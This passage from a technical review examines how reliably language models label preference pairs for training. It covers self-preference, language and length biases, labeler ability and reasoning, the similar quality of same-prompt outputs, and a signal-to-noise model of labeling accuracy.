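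Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of a panel of three other LLMs, and found that self-preference fell from 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. But the opponent in every comparison was the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B. If the panel gave the smallest model's answers 5 percent of the wins and that model chose at random, it would give its own answers 50 percent, and this measure would record 45 points of self-preference where there is none.

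Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions where the labeler's own answer was the worse one, and replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model. If the labeler favored the replacement as often as it had favored the original, its votes for its own answer were ordinary bad judgment. On math problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers a 48 percent chance of winning, and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Across all the experiments, this comparison removed about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference.

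The remaining self-preference was clearer in the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers on math problems by 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, although this figure comes from only 20 questions. Larger models thus make fewer of the mistakes that resemble self-preference, but there is no good evidence that they have less actual self-preference.

Two methods have reduced labelers' preference for their own outputs. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the labeler choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority of the five choices as the label. This cut the bias by 31.5 percent on average in four strongly biased models. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both outputs in the same style, which reduced self-preference in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

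Self-preference, a labeler's tendency to favor its own writing style, biases labels when the outputs come from different models, because their styles differ. In a same-prompt pair, one model wrote both outputs, so the labeler can't favor one because of its author, but it could still favor the one with more familiar wording.

### Language

Familiarity may also be part of why LLM labelers prefer some languages over others. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business. When only one answer was in English, most models favored it, whether or not it was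 correct.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the preference for English was only a preference for predictable text. They measured each answer's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the wording a low probability. Answers with lower perplexity were more likely to be chosen, but the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in size, and the preference for English remained among answers with similar perplexity.

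A preference for English is labeler bias, and developers can avoid it by comparing only outputs in the same language. This does not fix the labelers' lower accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba, which looks more like a lack of ability.

### Lack of ability

A labeler that can't solve a problem often can't tell which of two solutions is right. Li and colleagues at Tencent had people check ChatGPT's labels on 500 pairs from each of several categories. Measured against human judgment, the labels were 78 percent accurate on open questions, but only 56 percent on math problems and 48 percent on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have done as well.

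Asking it to solve each problem first was not enough. Li and colleagues suggest that it sometimes didn't have the right answer, and sometimes failed to follow the whole sequence of solving, checking and scoring. They replaced this sequence with three simpler stages:

1. Give the labeler the known answer to the problem and have it check the final answer in each output.
2. Rank every output with a correct final answer above every output with a wrong one.
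3. Have the labeler compare the reasoning of the correct outputs. Treat two wrong outputs as tied, and don't train on that pair.

Giving the labeler the right answers raised its accuracy to 80 percent on math and 82 percent on multiple-choice questions. Overall accuracy rose from 58.60 to 68.35 percent, even though nothing had changed for the other categories. The cost per prompt rose from 0.32 yuan to about 0.35. But the method works only if the right answers are already known, because it removes the need to solve the problem and doesn't make the labeler better at solving it.

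This problem is much smaller with newer models. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67 percent for GPT-4o and 96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models' accuracies differed by less than two points on MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference. Better problem-solving evidently helps a labeler most when one answer is objectively correct.

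If a labeler can't work out which output is better and picks one at random, its errors are noise. Often, though, it relies on something easier to judge, such as position, length or polish. Errors from relying on position are still noise if the outputs are shown in random order, but relying on length or polish biases the labels toward longer or more polished outputs. Making the labeler better at solving problems should therefore also reduce some of this bias.

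### What reasoning fixes

Jayarao and colleagues tested whether labelers do better when they reason before answering. They ran three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with and without reasoning, and showed every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last column, the model did not reason but had a rubric, a short list of criteria written for that type of task.

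| Type of pair | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Math, code and logic | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

On average, reasoning added 10.5 points and less than doubled the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and took eight times as much computation. The rubric did better than reasoning only on safety. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends on applying a specific policy, including rules for when a refusal is right and when it is excessive.

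Reasoning also made the labels less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the outputs swapped places rose from 83 to 91 percent, and the share that stayed the same when padding was added rose from 74 to 83 percent. But a labeler still needs some ability of its own. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent accuracy on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning.

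These gains may not carry over to strong labelers, which have less room to improve. In the results on soft labels, GPT-4o agreed slightly less with the RewardBench labels when it reasoned first. Reasoning also does not reliably reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the bias, and Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results after controlling for bad judgment. Reasoning seems to help mainly by making up for a lack of ability, and a labeler that prefers its own style can still reach that preference by reasoning.

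### Human errors and the rule of thumb

Some human errors are close to random. A tired or hurried rater may skim both outputs, and one contractor who spoke to Cox admitted to picking at random. People also contradict themselves, and Zarei and colleagues cite a study in which assessors gave different scores to identical summaries.

Other human errors are systematic, and LLMs make some of the same ones. Earlier work on summaries, also cited by Zarei and colleagues, found that people rate longer summaries as better. A rater who doesn't check the facts may also be persuaded by a false claim that is stated confidently.

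The results of *HRLAIF* suggest that people favor polished outputs too. After a model was trained on ChatGPT's original labels, without the staged checking, human evaluators preferred its outputs more often than before in direct comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. *HRLAIF* attributes the increase in preference to better style and the drop in satisfaction to more factual and other errors. Some of the gains and losses may have come from different prompts, so this doesn't prove that people overlooked the errors when they compared outputs.

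Lambert offers a rule of thumb, without measurements, that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The claim that human data is noisy holds up well, since people often disagree about the same pair. Human data is low-bias only by comparison. Many individual raters' habits cancel out over a large group, but shared preferences remain, such as a liking for length or, in Anthropic's early data, the crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies. When one LLM labels the whole dataset, even its most peculiar habits are repeated throughout. Ansari and colleagues therefore recommend panels of models from different families, though a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share.

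Synthetic labels can be "low-noise" in the sense that repeated runs agree, and still be biased. Norman and colleagues ran labelers several times on the same pairs and found reliability above 0.95 even for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the most position-biased models they tested. They used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They cite other work in which the rate of identical verdicts fell to as low as 70 percent at temperature 1.

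A labeler can be repeatable and still produce noisy labels. One that always picks the first output is perfectly repeatable, but if the outputs are in random order, its labels are no more accurate than coin flips. The rule therefore applies to a capable labeler that judges each pair in both orders, but not to the LLaMA labelers in *RLCD*, whose lack of ability would have made their labels noisy as well as biased.

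## Why two outputs of the same prompt are of similar quality

Even an unbiased labeler will struggle if neither output is clearly better. Human labelers had this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to pick the best of four outputs that a GPT-2 model had produced for one prompt. The researchers tried the task themselves and agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38 to 46 percent of choices, depending on the task. They wrote that comparisons between similar outputs have no clear right answer, and that such comparisons played a large role in their training because they sampled the outputs from a single policy.

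Yang and colleagues make the same argument in *RLCD*. Part of it is true by definition, and the rest depends on how much a model's outputs vary in quality, which differs a lot between tasks.

### Two draws from one distribution

Sampling a model twice on one prompt gives two draws from the same distribution of outputs. Both have the same expected quality, so any gap between them comes from the luck of sampling. If quality on that prompt is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the average gap is

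$$E|q_1 - q_2| = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

The formula does not include average quality, so a consistently mediocre model produces pairs as close in quality as a consistently excellent one. Suppose a model's outputs average 7 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two of them will differ by 0.56 points on average. If the second output comes instead from a model that averages 8 points with the same standard deviation, they will differ by 1.05 points on average.

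This makes same-prompt pairs close only if $s$ is small. One reason to expect a small $s$ is that the model has the same knowledge and habits in every run, so its strengths and mistakes recur. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 sampled answers to each question lowered the accuracy of every model tested, because that answer was often the misconception. This method normally improves accuracy, because random errors vary while the right answer repeats.

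### How post-training narrows the distribution

Post-training turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant in several stages. Karouzos and colleagues studied how these stages affect the variety of outputs in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished instruction-following model. By another measure, the 16 outputs amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones before post-training and 1.8 after.

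In the reasoning model's stories, distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the variety of word sequences rose. So two outputs can use different wording and still have much the same content.

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from examples written by only two other models. The instruction-following model lost 38 percent of the base model's diversity at that stage and another 23 percent during DPO. Preference training can make the policy's later outputs more alike, which probably makes the next round of pairs closer in quality.

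Some of this loss of variety comes from the removal of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs. It was 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent on math, and under 10 percent on one coding test. A model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer preference pairs in which one output is right and the other wrong. If it also uses fewer approaches, two correct outputs differ less.

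Post-training narrows a model's outputs from the first few words. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama models they studied, post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings and the post-trained model between two and three.

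Post-training can't explain the close pairs in *RLCD*, because they came from LLaMA-7B, a base model. Yang and colleagues were concerned with closeness only in the attribute being labeled. Two replies may differ in tone, length and content and still be equally harmful, like the two pieces of advice on spreading an insulting claim.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves on requests with no single right answer. They took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 outputs per request from each of 25 models. They calculated the average similarity between each model's outputs for the same request, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Randomly paired outputs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

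Outputs from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words. So taking the two outputs from different models doesn't guarantee that they will differ much, especially if the models are closely related.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated outputs are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. This explains much of the original result but not all of it, since the same-prompt pairs in *Artificial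 Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found an average similarity within a model of 0.805, nearly the same as in *Artificial Hivemind*. When those models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent included a river.

It is still unclear whether people would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they did not use the pilot as a baseline.

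Similar content is also only indirect evidence of similar quality. One wrong digit barely changes an embedding but can make an answer wrong, and two unrelated metaphors can be equally good. The human ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* are more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 outputs and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which output was better, and the average ratings of alternative outputs were often similar.

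Jiang and colleagues then compared these ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM labelers. The scores correlated less strongly with the human ratings among outputs of similar quality, and among those that people disagreed about. They suspect that the models had learned mostly from clearer cases. But some drop was inevitable for outputs of similar quality, because a correlation falls when the range of quality shrinks, even if the labeler's errors stay the same size.

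### Quality varies more between prompts than within them

Sampling a model several times on the same prompt shows how much the quality of its outputs varies. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports scores for 22,334 outputs from nine models, which answered 497 prompts five times each. Differences between prompts explained 44 percent of the variance in scores, and differences in the models' overall quality explained 7.4 percent. Another 24 percent came from some models being better on particular prompts. The remaining 25 percent was variation between outputs of the same model on the same prompt, and only this part can make two such outputs differ in score.

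Two outputs from one model on the same prompt can differ through only 25 percent of the variance, compared with 56 percent (7.4 plus 24 plus 25) for outputs from different models on that prompt. Gaps grow with the square root of variance, so the typical gap between the one model's outputs is about two thirds as large ($\sqrt{25/56}$). It is about half as large as the gap between one model's outputs to two different prompts. If the scoring was inconsistent, some of the 25 percent is scoring error and the true gaps between one model's outputs to the same prompt are smaller.

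*CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the same kind of breakdown for five models on MT-Bench. For the Qwen model, the variance was 1.53 between prompts and 0.27 between regenerated answers. For the GPT model, these figures were 0.63 and 0.08. For Gemini and Claude, the estimated variance between regenerated answers was zero, so any differences were too small to detect against the noise in the scores. For all five models, changing the judge affected the score more than regenerating the answer did.

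The share of the variance in scores that is between prompts depends on who does the scoring. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of outputs with human ratings, *Poolwise* (2026) found that 34 to 64 percent of the variance in six reward models' scores was between prompts. In the human ratings of the same outputs, the share was about zero. Perhaps people grade an answer relative to how good an answer its prompt allows, so a decent answer to a hard question gets the same mark as a decent answer to an easy one. This weakens the claim that quality varies mostly between prompts, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models on a single prompt, because the prompt's contribution is the same for each model.

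How much of the variance lies within prompts also depends on the type of task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that only 19 percent of the variance was within prompts for chat, compared with 70 percent for math problems with right or wrong answers.

### When answers are right or wrong

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, two independent attempts can split in two ways: the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. The probability that exactly one is right is therefore

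$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the share of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer is 50 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 18 percent when $p$ is 0.9 and 9.5 percent when $p$ is 0.95. The premise that two outputs of the same prompt are of similar quality therefore fails badly on problems that the model solves half the time, but it becomes true again as the model improves. In the Olmo 3 experiments, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished reasoning model. If every problem were equally hard, the share of these mixed pairs would fall from 49 to 13 percent.

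Split pairs are rarer than the average success rate suggests because some problems are harder than others. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50 percent, but no pair of attempts splits. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on each of 107 planning and optimization tasks. The model succeeded every time on 14 tasks and only some of the time on 33. When three runs have mixed results, two of the three possible pairs split, so the overall split rate is 33/107 × 2/3, or about 21 percent. These counts put the average success rate between 23 and 34 percent, for which the formula predicts a split rate of 36 to 45 percent.

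The correction is simple if we know $\rho$, the share of the variance in results that lies between tasks:

$$P(\text{exactly one is right}) = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-\rho)$$

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated $\rho$ by running models 64 times per question on GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools. On its hardest level, GPT-5 with web search succeeded 44 percent of the time on average and had a $\rho$ of 0.63. About 18 percent of its pairs would split, with one attempt succeeding and the other failing, compared with 49 percent if every question had the same success rate. GPT-4o had a $\rho$ of only 0.30, so 70 percent of the variance was between runs of the same question. But it succeeded just 6.6 percent of the time, so only about 9 percent of its pairs would split, and in nearly all the others both attempts would fail.

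### Long tasks and high temperatures

Two runs of a long agentic task, in which a model works through many steps with tools, can also differ widely in quality when the result gets a graded score. *PLE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 85 engineering tasks, running each task three times in each of seven agent programs. The best and worst of the three runs differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, which means that any two runs differed by 10.3 points on average. In 105 of the 595 combinations of task and program, the best and worst runs were at least 30 points apart.

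The scoring rule explains some of this. For many of the design tasks, 60 percent of the score depends on the design's quality, but a design that breaks any safety or feasibility constraint gets none of that 60 percent. In one of the agent programs, the model's designs met 91 percent of their constraints on average, but only 41 percent of the designs met all the essential ones. Two runs can meet nearly the same number of constraints and still get very different scores because one run broke a single essential constraint. Real engineering work has similar thresholds, so the large gaps are not just an artifact of the scoring.

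Raising the sampling temperature also makes outputs differ more in quality, because it makes improbable tokens more likely. If one token has a probability of 90 percent and the alternative 10 percent at temperature 1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75 and 25 percent. Much of the added difference comes from outputs getting worse. Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. When they used a temperature of 2 with a filter against improbable tokens, 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Developers can also widen the gap in quality without randomly making one of the outputs worse.

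### Three kinds of pair that are hard to rank

Some pairs are hard to rank because the outputs are nearly identical, such as two paraphrases of one summary or two correct solutions that use the same method. Their quality differs so little that choosing the worse one does little harm.

In other pairs, the two outputs have different strengths that balance out. For example, one answer is brief and the other thorough, or one metaphor is clear and the other surprising. These outputs may have little in common, and a reader may strongly prefer one of them, but preferences mostly cancel out over many readers, as with the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* that divided the 25 raters.

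Two outputs can also differ greatly in quality in a way that is hard to see. One of two long proofs may contain an invalid step, or one of two building designs may break a safety rule on a single sheet. The two outputs look similar in quality to a labeler that can't find the flaw. On the math problems in Landesberg's study, the labeler achieved only 30 percent of the improvement possible with perfect selection, even though the same problem often had both right and wrong answers to choose from.

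A labeler may give the same small margin in all three cases. If developers discard every pair with a small margin, they lose little when the outputs are nearly identical, but they also discard pairs containing the hidden errors that are most important to train the policy to avoid.

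## Why small quality differences are hard to rank

Even an unbiased labeler gets some labels wrong, most often when the two outputs are close in quality. In an appendix to *RLCD*, Yang and colleagues describe this with a small statistical model. They treat the quality gap as signal and the labeler's errors in judging quality as noise, then calculate how often the noise reverses the label.

### The signal-to-noise model

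Suppose the quality of a model's outputs for one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_G$. The labeler misreads the quality of each output by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_D$. It then picks whichever output seems better.

We can calculate the accuracy of these labels geometrically. The true difference between the outputs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_G$, and the difference between the two misreadings has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_D$. If we divide each difference by its standard deviation and plot the results as a point, with the true difference as $x$ and the difference in misreadings as $y$, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

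When the first output is better, $x$ is positive, and the label is wrong if $\sigma_G x + \sigma_D y$ is negative. The points that satisfy both conditions fill a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arctan(\sigma_G/\sigma_D)$. An identical wedge on the other side of the origin holds the errors on pairs whose second output is better. Together the wedges take up the share of the full circle that is mislabeled, which leaves

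$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_D}$$

Accuracy is 75 percent if the two standard deviations are equal, 65 percent if the outputs vary half as much as the misreadings, and 85 percent if they vary twice as much. To reach 90 percent, the outputs must vary about three times as much as the misreadings, and to reach 95 percent, more than six times as much.

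These are averages over all the pairs that a model produces. For a pair with a known quality gap $d$, the label is correct if the misreadings don't outweigh the gap:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_D}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Its S-shaped curve is nearly the same as that of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

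| Quality gap, in multiples of $\sigma_D$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

Yang and colleagues set both standard deviations to 1 and simulated 100 million pairs. Among pairs with a gap of at most 0.2, only 52.8 percent of the labels were correct. That is lower than the 56 percent in the table because most of these gaps are smaller than 0.2. Pairs this close make up about 11 percent of the total, and would make up 22 percent if the outputs varied half as much.

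Labeling a close pair repeatedly improves accuracy only slowly. Averaging $k$ independent readings of each output divides the typical misreading by $\sqrt{k}$, so a pair with a gap of 0.2 needs about 23 readings of each to reach 75 percent accuracy. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed. An LLM's repeated readings also tend to share errors, which averaging does not remove.

### When one model both writes and labels

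The equal standard deviations are a simplifying assumption. Yang and colleagues justify it by noting that the same LLaMA model wrote and labeled the outputs, but how much a model's outputs vary need not be related to how large its errors are in judging them. They suspected that these errors were larger in small models, because the labeling prompt contains both outputs and is therefore long.

Their data support this. They checked the labels against a reward model trained on human preferences. By this standard, 56 percent of LLaMA-7B's helpfulness labels were correct, and 66 percent of LLaMA-30B's. By the formula, LLaMA-7B's misreadings were about five times as large as the variation in its outputs, and LLaMA-30B's were nearly twice as large. Both ratios are probably too high, because the reward model also made errors.

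For harmlessness, only 44 and 46 percent of the labels were correct. The formula can't produce a figure below 50 percent, however large the misreadings are, and neither can random errors in the reward model, so the labelers must have been biased toward the wrong output. One possible reason is that several of the labeling instructions called for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. A labeler that rewards helpfulness will often choose the reply that helps more with a harmful request.

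The model rules out such a lean because it assumes misreadings are independent of each other and of the true quality. Relaxing this assumption can raise or lower the accuracy.

If the labeler overrates both outputs or underrates both, the shared part of the error cancels in the comparison. A correlation of $r$ between the two errors changes $\sigma_D$ in the formulas to $\sigma_D\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effective noise and raises accuracy from 75 to 85 percent. Two outputs of one prompt share a topic, a style and often an approach, so the labeler's errors on them are probably correlated, and it may rank them more accurately than the basic model predicts.

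Misreadings can also depend on quality, which is the greater danger when one model both writes and labels. A model that makes a mistake because it learned something false is likely to fail to detect the same mistake when it labels. If the labeler misses a fraction $c$ of every difference in quality, the signal shrinks from $\sigma_G$ to $(1-c)\,\sigma_G$. Missing half of every difference lowers accuracy from 75 to 65 percent. If the labeler misses all of it, its labels are random even on pairs with a large gap. If mistakes make the labeler more likely to prefer an output, $c$ is above 1, and accuracy drops below 50 percent and gets worse as the gap grows.

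### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg tested how well labelers pick the best answer to a prompt, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt came with four answers of broadly similar quality, and each answer had a reference score. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get weak answers from every model, and GPT-5 gave those answers lower scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

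A developer who kept the answer GPT-5 chose for each prompt would have gained little. Landesberg measured the gain as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the labeler captures. Always choosing the best answer would give 100 percent recovery, and GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent. It chose the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

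The signal-to-noise model predicts something close to this. If a labeler's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality among the answers to one prompt, then an answer that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only $\rho$ standard deviations better. Choosing the top score therefore captures a share $\rho$ of the possible gain, provided that quality and errors are normally distributed and no scores tie. For GPT-5 that would be 27 percent. Landesberg also tested five other labelers on 500 of the prompts:

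| Labeler | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all six labelers, the prediction is within six points of the result. This is not a strong test of the model, because both columns come from the same scores. But it does show that the correlation within prompts is the number to check before trusting a labeler to rank outputs of the same prompt.

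A single obviously bad answer can hide a model's difficulty in ranking similar ones. Landesberg had a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

Two of the four answers came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one came from that model with different instructions, and one came from the larger Llama-405B. Only one of the six possible pairs therefore compared two samples from the same model with the same instructions, so the main result may overstate how well labelers rank a policy's own samples.

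An appendix describes a small test of that task. Llama-3.3-70B answered each of 24 prompts four times, GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but GPT-4.1-mini found the best answer only 27.4 percent of the time and captured just 2.2 percent of the possible gain, compared with 43.6 percent in the larger test. Twenty-four prompts are too few to give a reliable figure, and the two tests used different references, but the signal-to-noise model does predict a drop when answers vary less.

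### Ties and coarse scores

When an LLM scores outputs one at a time, it often gives both outputs of a close pair the same score. GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. As a result, 67 percent of the pairs tied, and for 99 percent of the prompts at least two answers shared the top score. In Landesberg's example, four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, so choosing among them at random yields 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

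The number of available scores seems to matter less than how the labeler uses them. In Landesberg's simulations, a labeler that spread its scores evenly over 20 levels lost less than three points of recovery compared with one using a continuous scale. Ties become a serious problem when the labeler gives nearly all the answers to a prompt the same few scores.

Showing the labeler both answers at once removes most ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 label 7,000 pairs directly, allowing ties. The share of ties was 3.9 percent, compared with 59.8 percent when the same answers were scored separately. Recovery, now for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures.

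GPT-5 could thus detect differences that the separate scores had not shown. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose steadily with the quality gap, from 66.3 percent on small gaps to 94.1 percent on large ones. By the formula for a known gap, that increase corresponds to a gap nearly four times as large.

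Direct comparison did not always help. When Landesberg had labelers compare all six pairs among four answers and pick the overall winner, recovery fell from 26.2 percent with separate scores to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5. The GPT-5 test covered only 40 prompts, and its 79.8 percent with separate scores is far above the 21.0 percent in the main test, so recovery evidently depends heavily on the details of the test. A developer would have to try both methods on the actual task.

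A labeler that must name a winner can still reveal a tie by changing its answer when the outputs trade places. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, counted ties this way. They asked four small open-weight models which of two passages better answered a search query, using passages that people had already graded for relevance. The models contradicted themselves on 24 to 45 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the test set. (The 24 is probably a misprint for 30, because the shares of right, wrong and tied pairs for that model add up to only 94 percent.)

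The contradictions became more common as the human grades got closer, as one would expect from position bias. But even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant, the models contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs.

Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were much more reliable. On one of the test sets, Qwen-3-8B chose the better passage in both orders on 51 percent of pairs and the worse one in both orders on only 4 percent. Across all models, 85 to 93 percent of the consistent verdicts were correct. Small labelers therefore fail on close pairs mainly by giving verdicts that change with the order of the passages, which a developer can detect by running each comparison again with the order swapped.

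### Confident labels on close pairs

An ideal soft label would give a close pair a probability near 0.5, so the pair would have little effect on training. In practice, labelers are often confident about pairs they can't rank. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the labeler gave its chosen passage a probability above 95 percent in both orders for about three quarters of the contradictory pairs. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, gives such a pair a soft label close to 0.5. A developer who ran only one order would record a label near 0 or 1.

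Landesberg compared the labeler's probabilities with the results on 490 pairs. When the next-token probability that answer A was better averaged 98 percent, A was better only 61 percent of the time. Asking the labeler to state the probability as a number worked better. When the stated probability averaged 88 percent, A was better 76 percent of the time. Stated probabilities were off by 12 points on average and next-token probabilities by 27. Bai and colleagues suspected that their labeler was well calibrated, but evidently not every labeler is.

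The difference between two separate scores is no better as a warning sign. In Landesberg's main test, the score margin between GPT-5's top two answers barely predicted how much a better choice would have gained. The margin was nearly always zero, and when it was large, GPT-5 was sometimes confidently wrong about a hard prompt. Asking for a score with a range of uncertainty was more informative in a trial on 500 prompts, where the prompts with the widest ranges had 3.6 times as much to gain from a better choice as those with the narrowest.

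### One right answer and one wrong

Two outputs can look alike even though one is correct and the other is not. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from such pairs. They sampled GPT-4o several times on difficult questions in academic subjects, reasoning, math and coding, and checked each answer automatically. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly some of the time, which gave them 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

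Tan and colleagues took both answers from one model because a weaker model's wrong answers might have been easy to spot, and a difference in style could have let the labeler judge by something other than correctness. They also reasoned that a model that can't reliably answer a question correctly will struggle to recognize the right answer.

GPT-4o labeled 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3 percent. Models trained to reason at length did better. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 75.4 percent, and o3-mini went from 70.6 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 80.9 percent at its highest.

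Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than guessing, which is a little harsh because each labeler saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A labeler that flipped a coin each time would score 25 percent, and only one that guessed but picked the same answer in both orders would score 50. The rule also favors reward models, which score each answer alone and so can't be affected by the order. This may partly explain why a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3 percent, when Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 40.9.

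Gemini 3.1 Pro has since nearly solved the test, scoring 96 percent in the evaluation by Norman and colleagues, but this doesn't show that a current model can rank its own outputs. The pairs come from questions that were hard for GPT-4o in 2024, and a newer model can often just solve the question and check which answer matches. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 percent on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9 percent. The new pairs were a little harder in general and much harder for Claude, which had written them.

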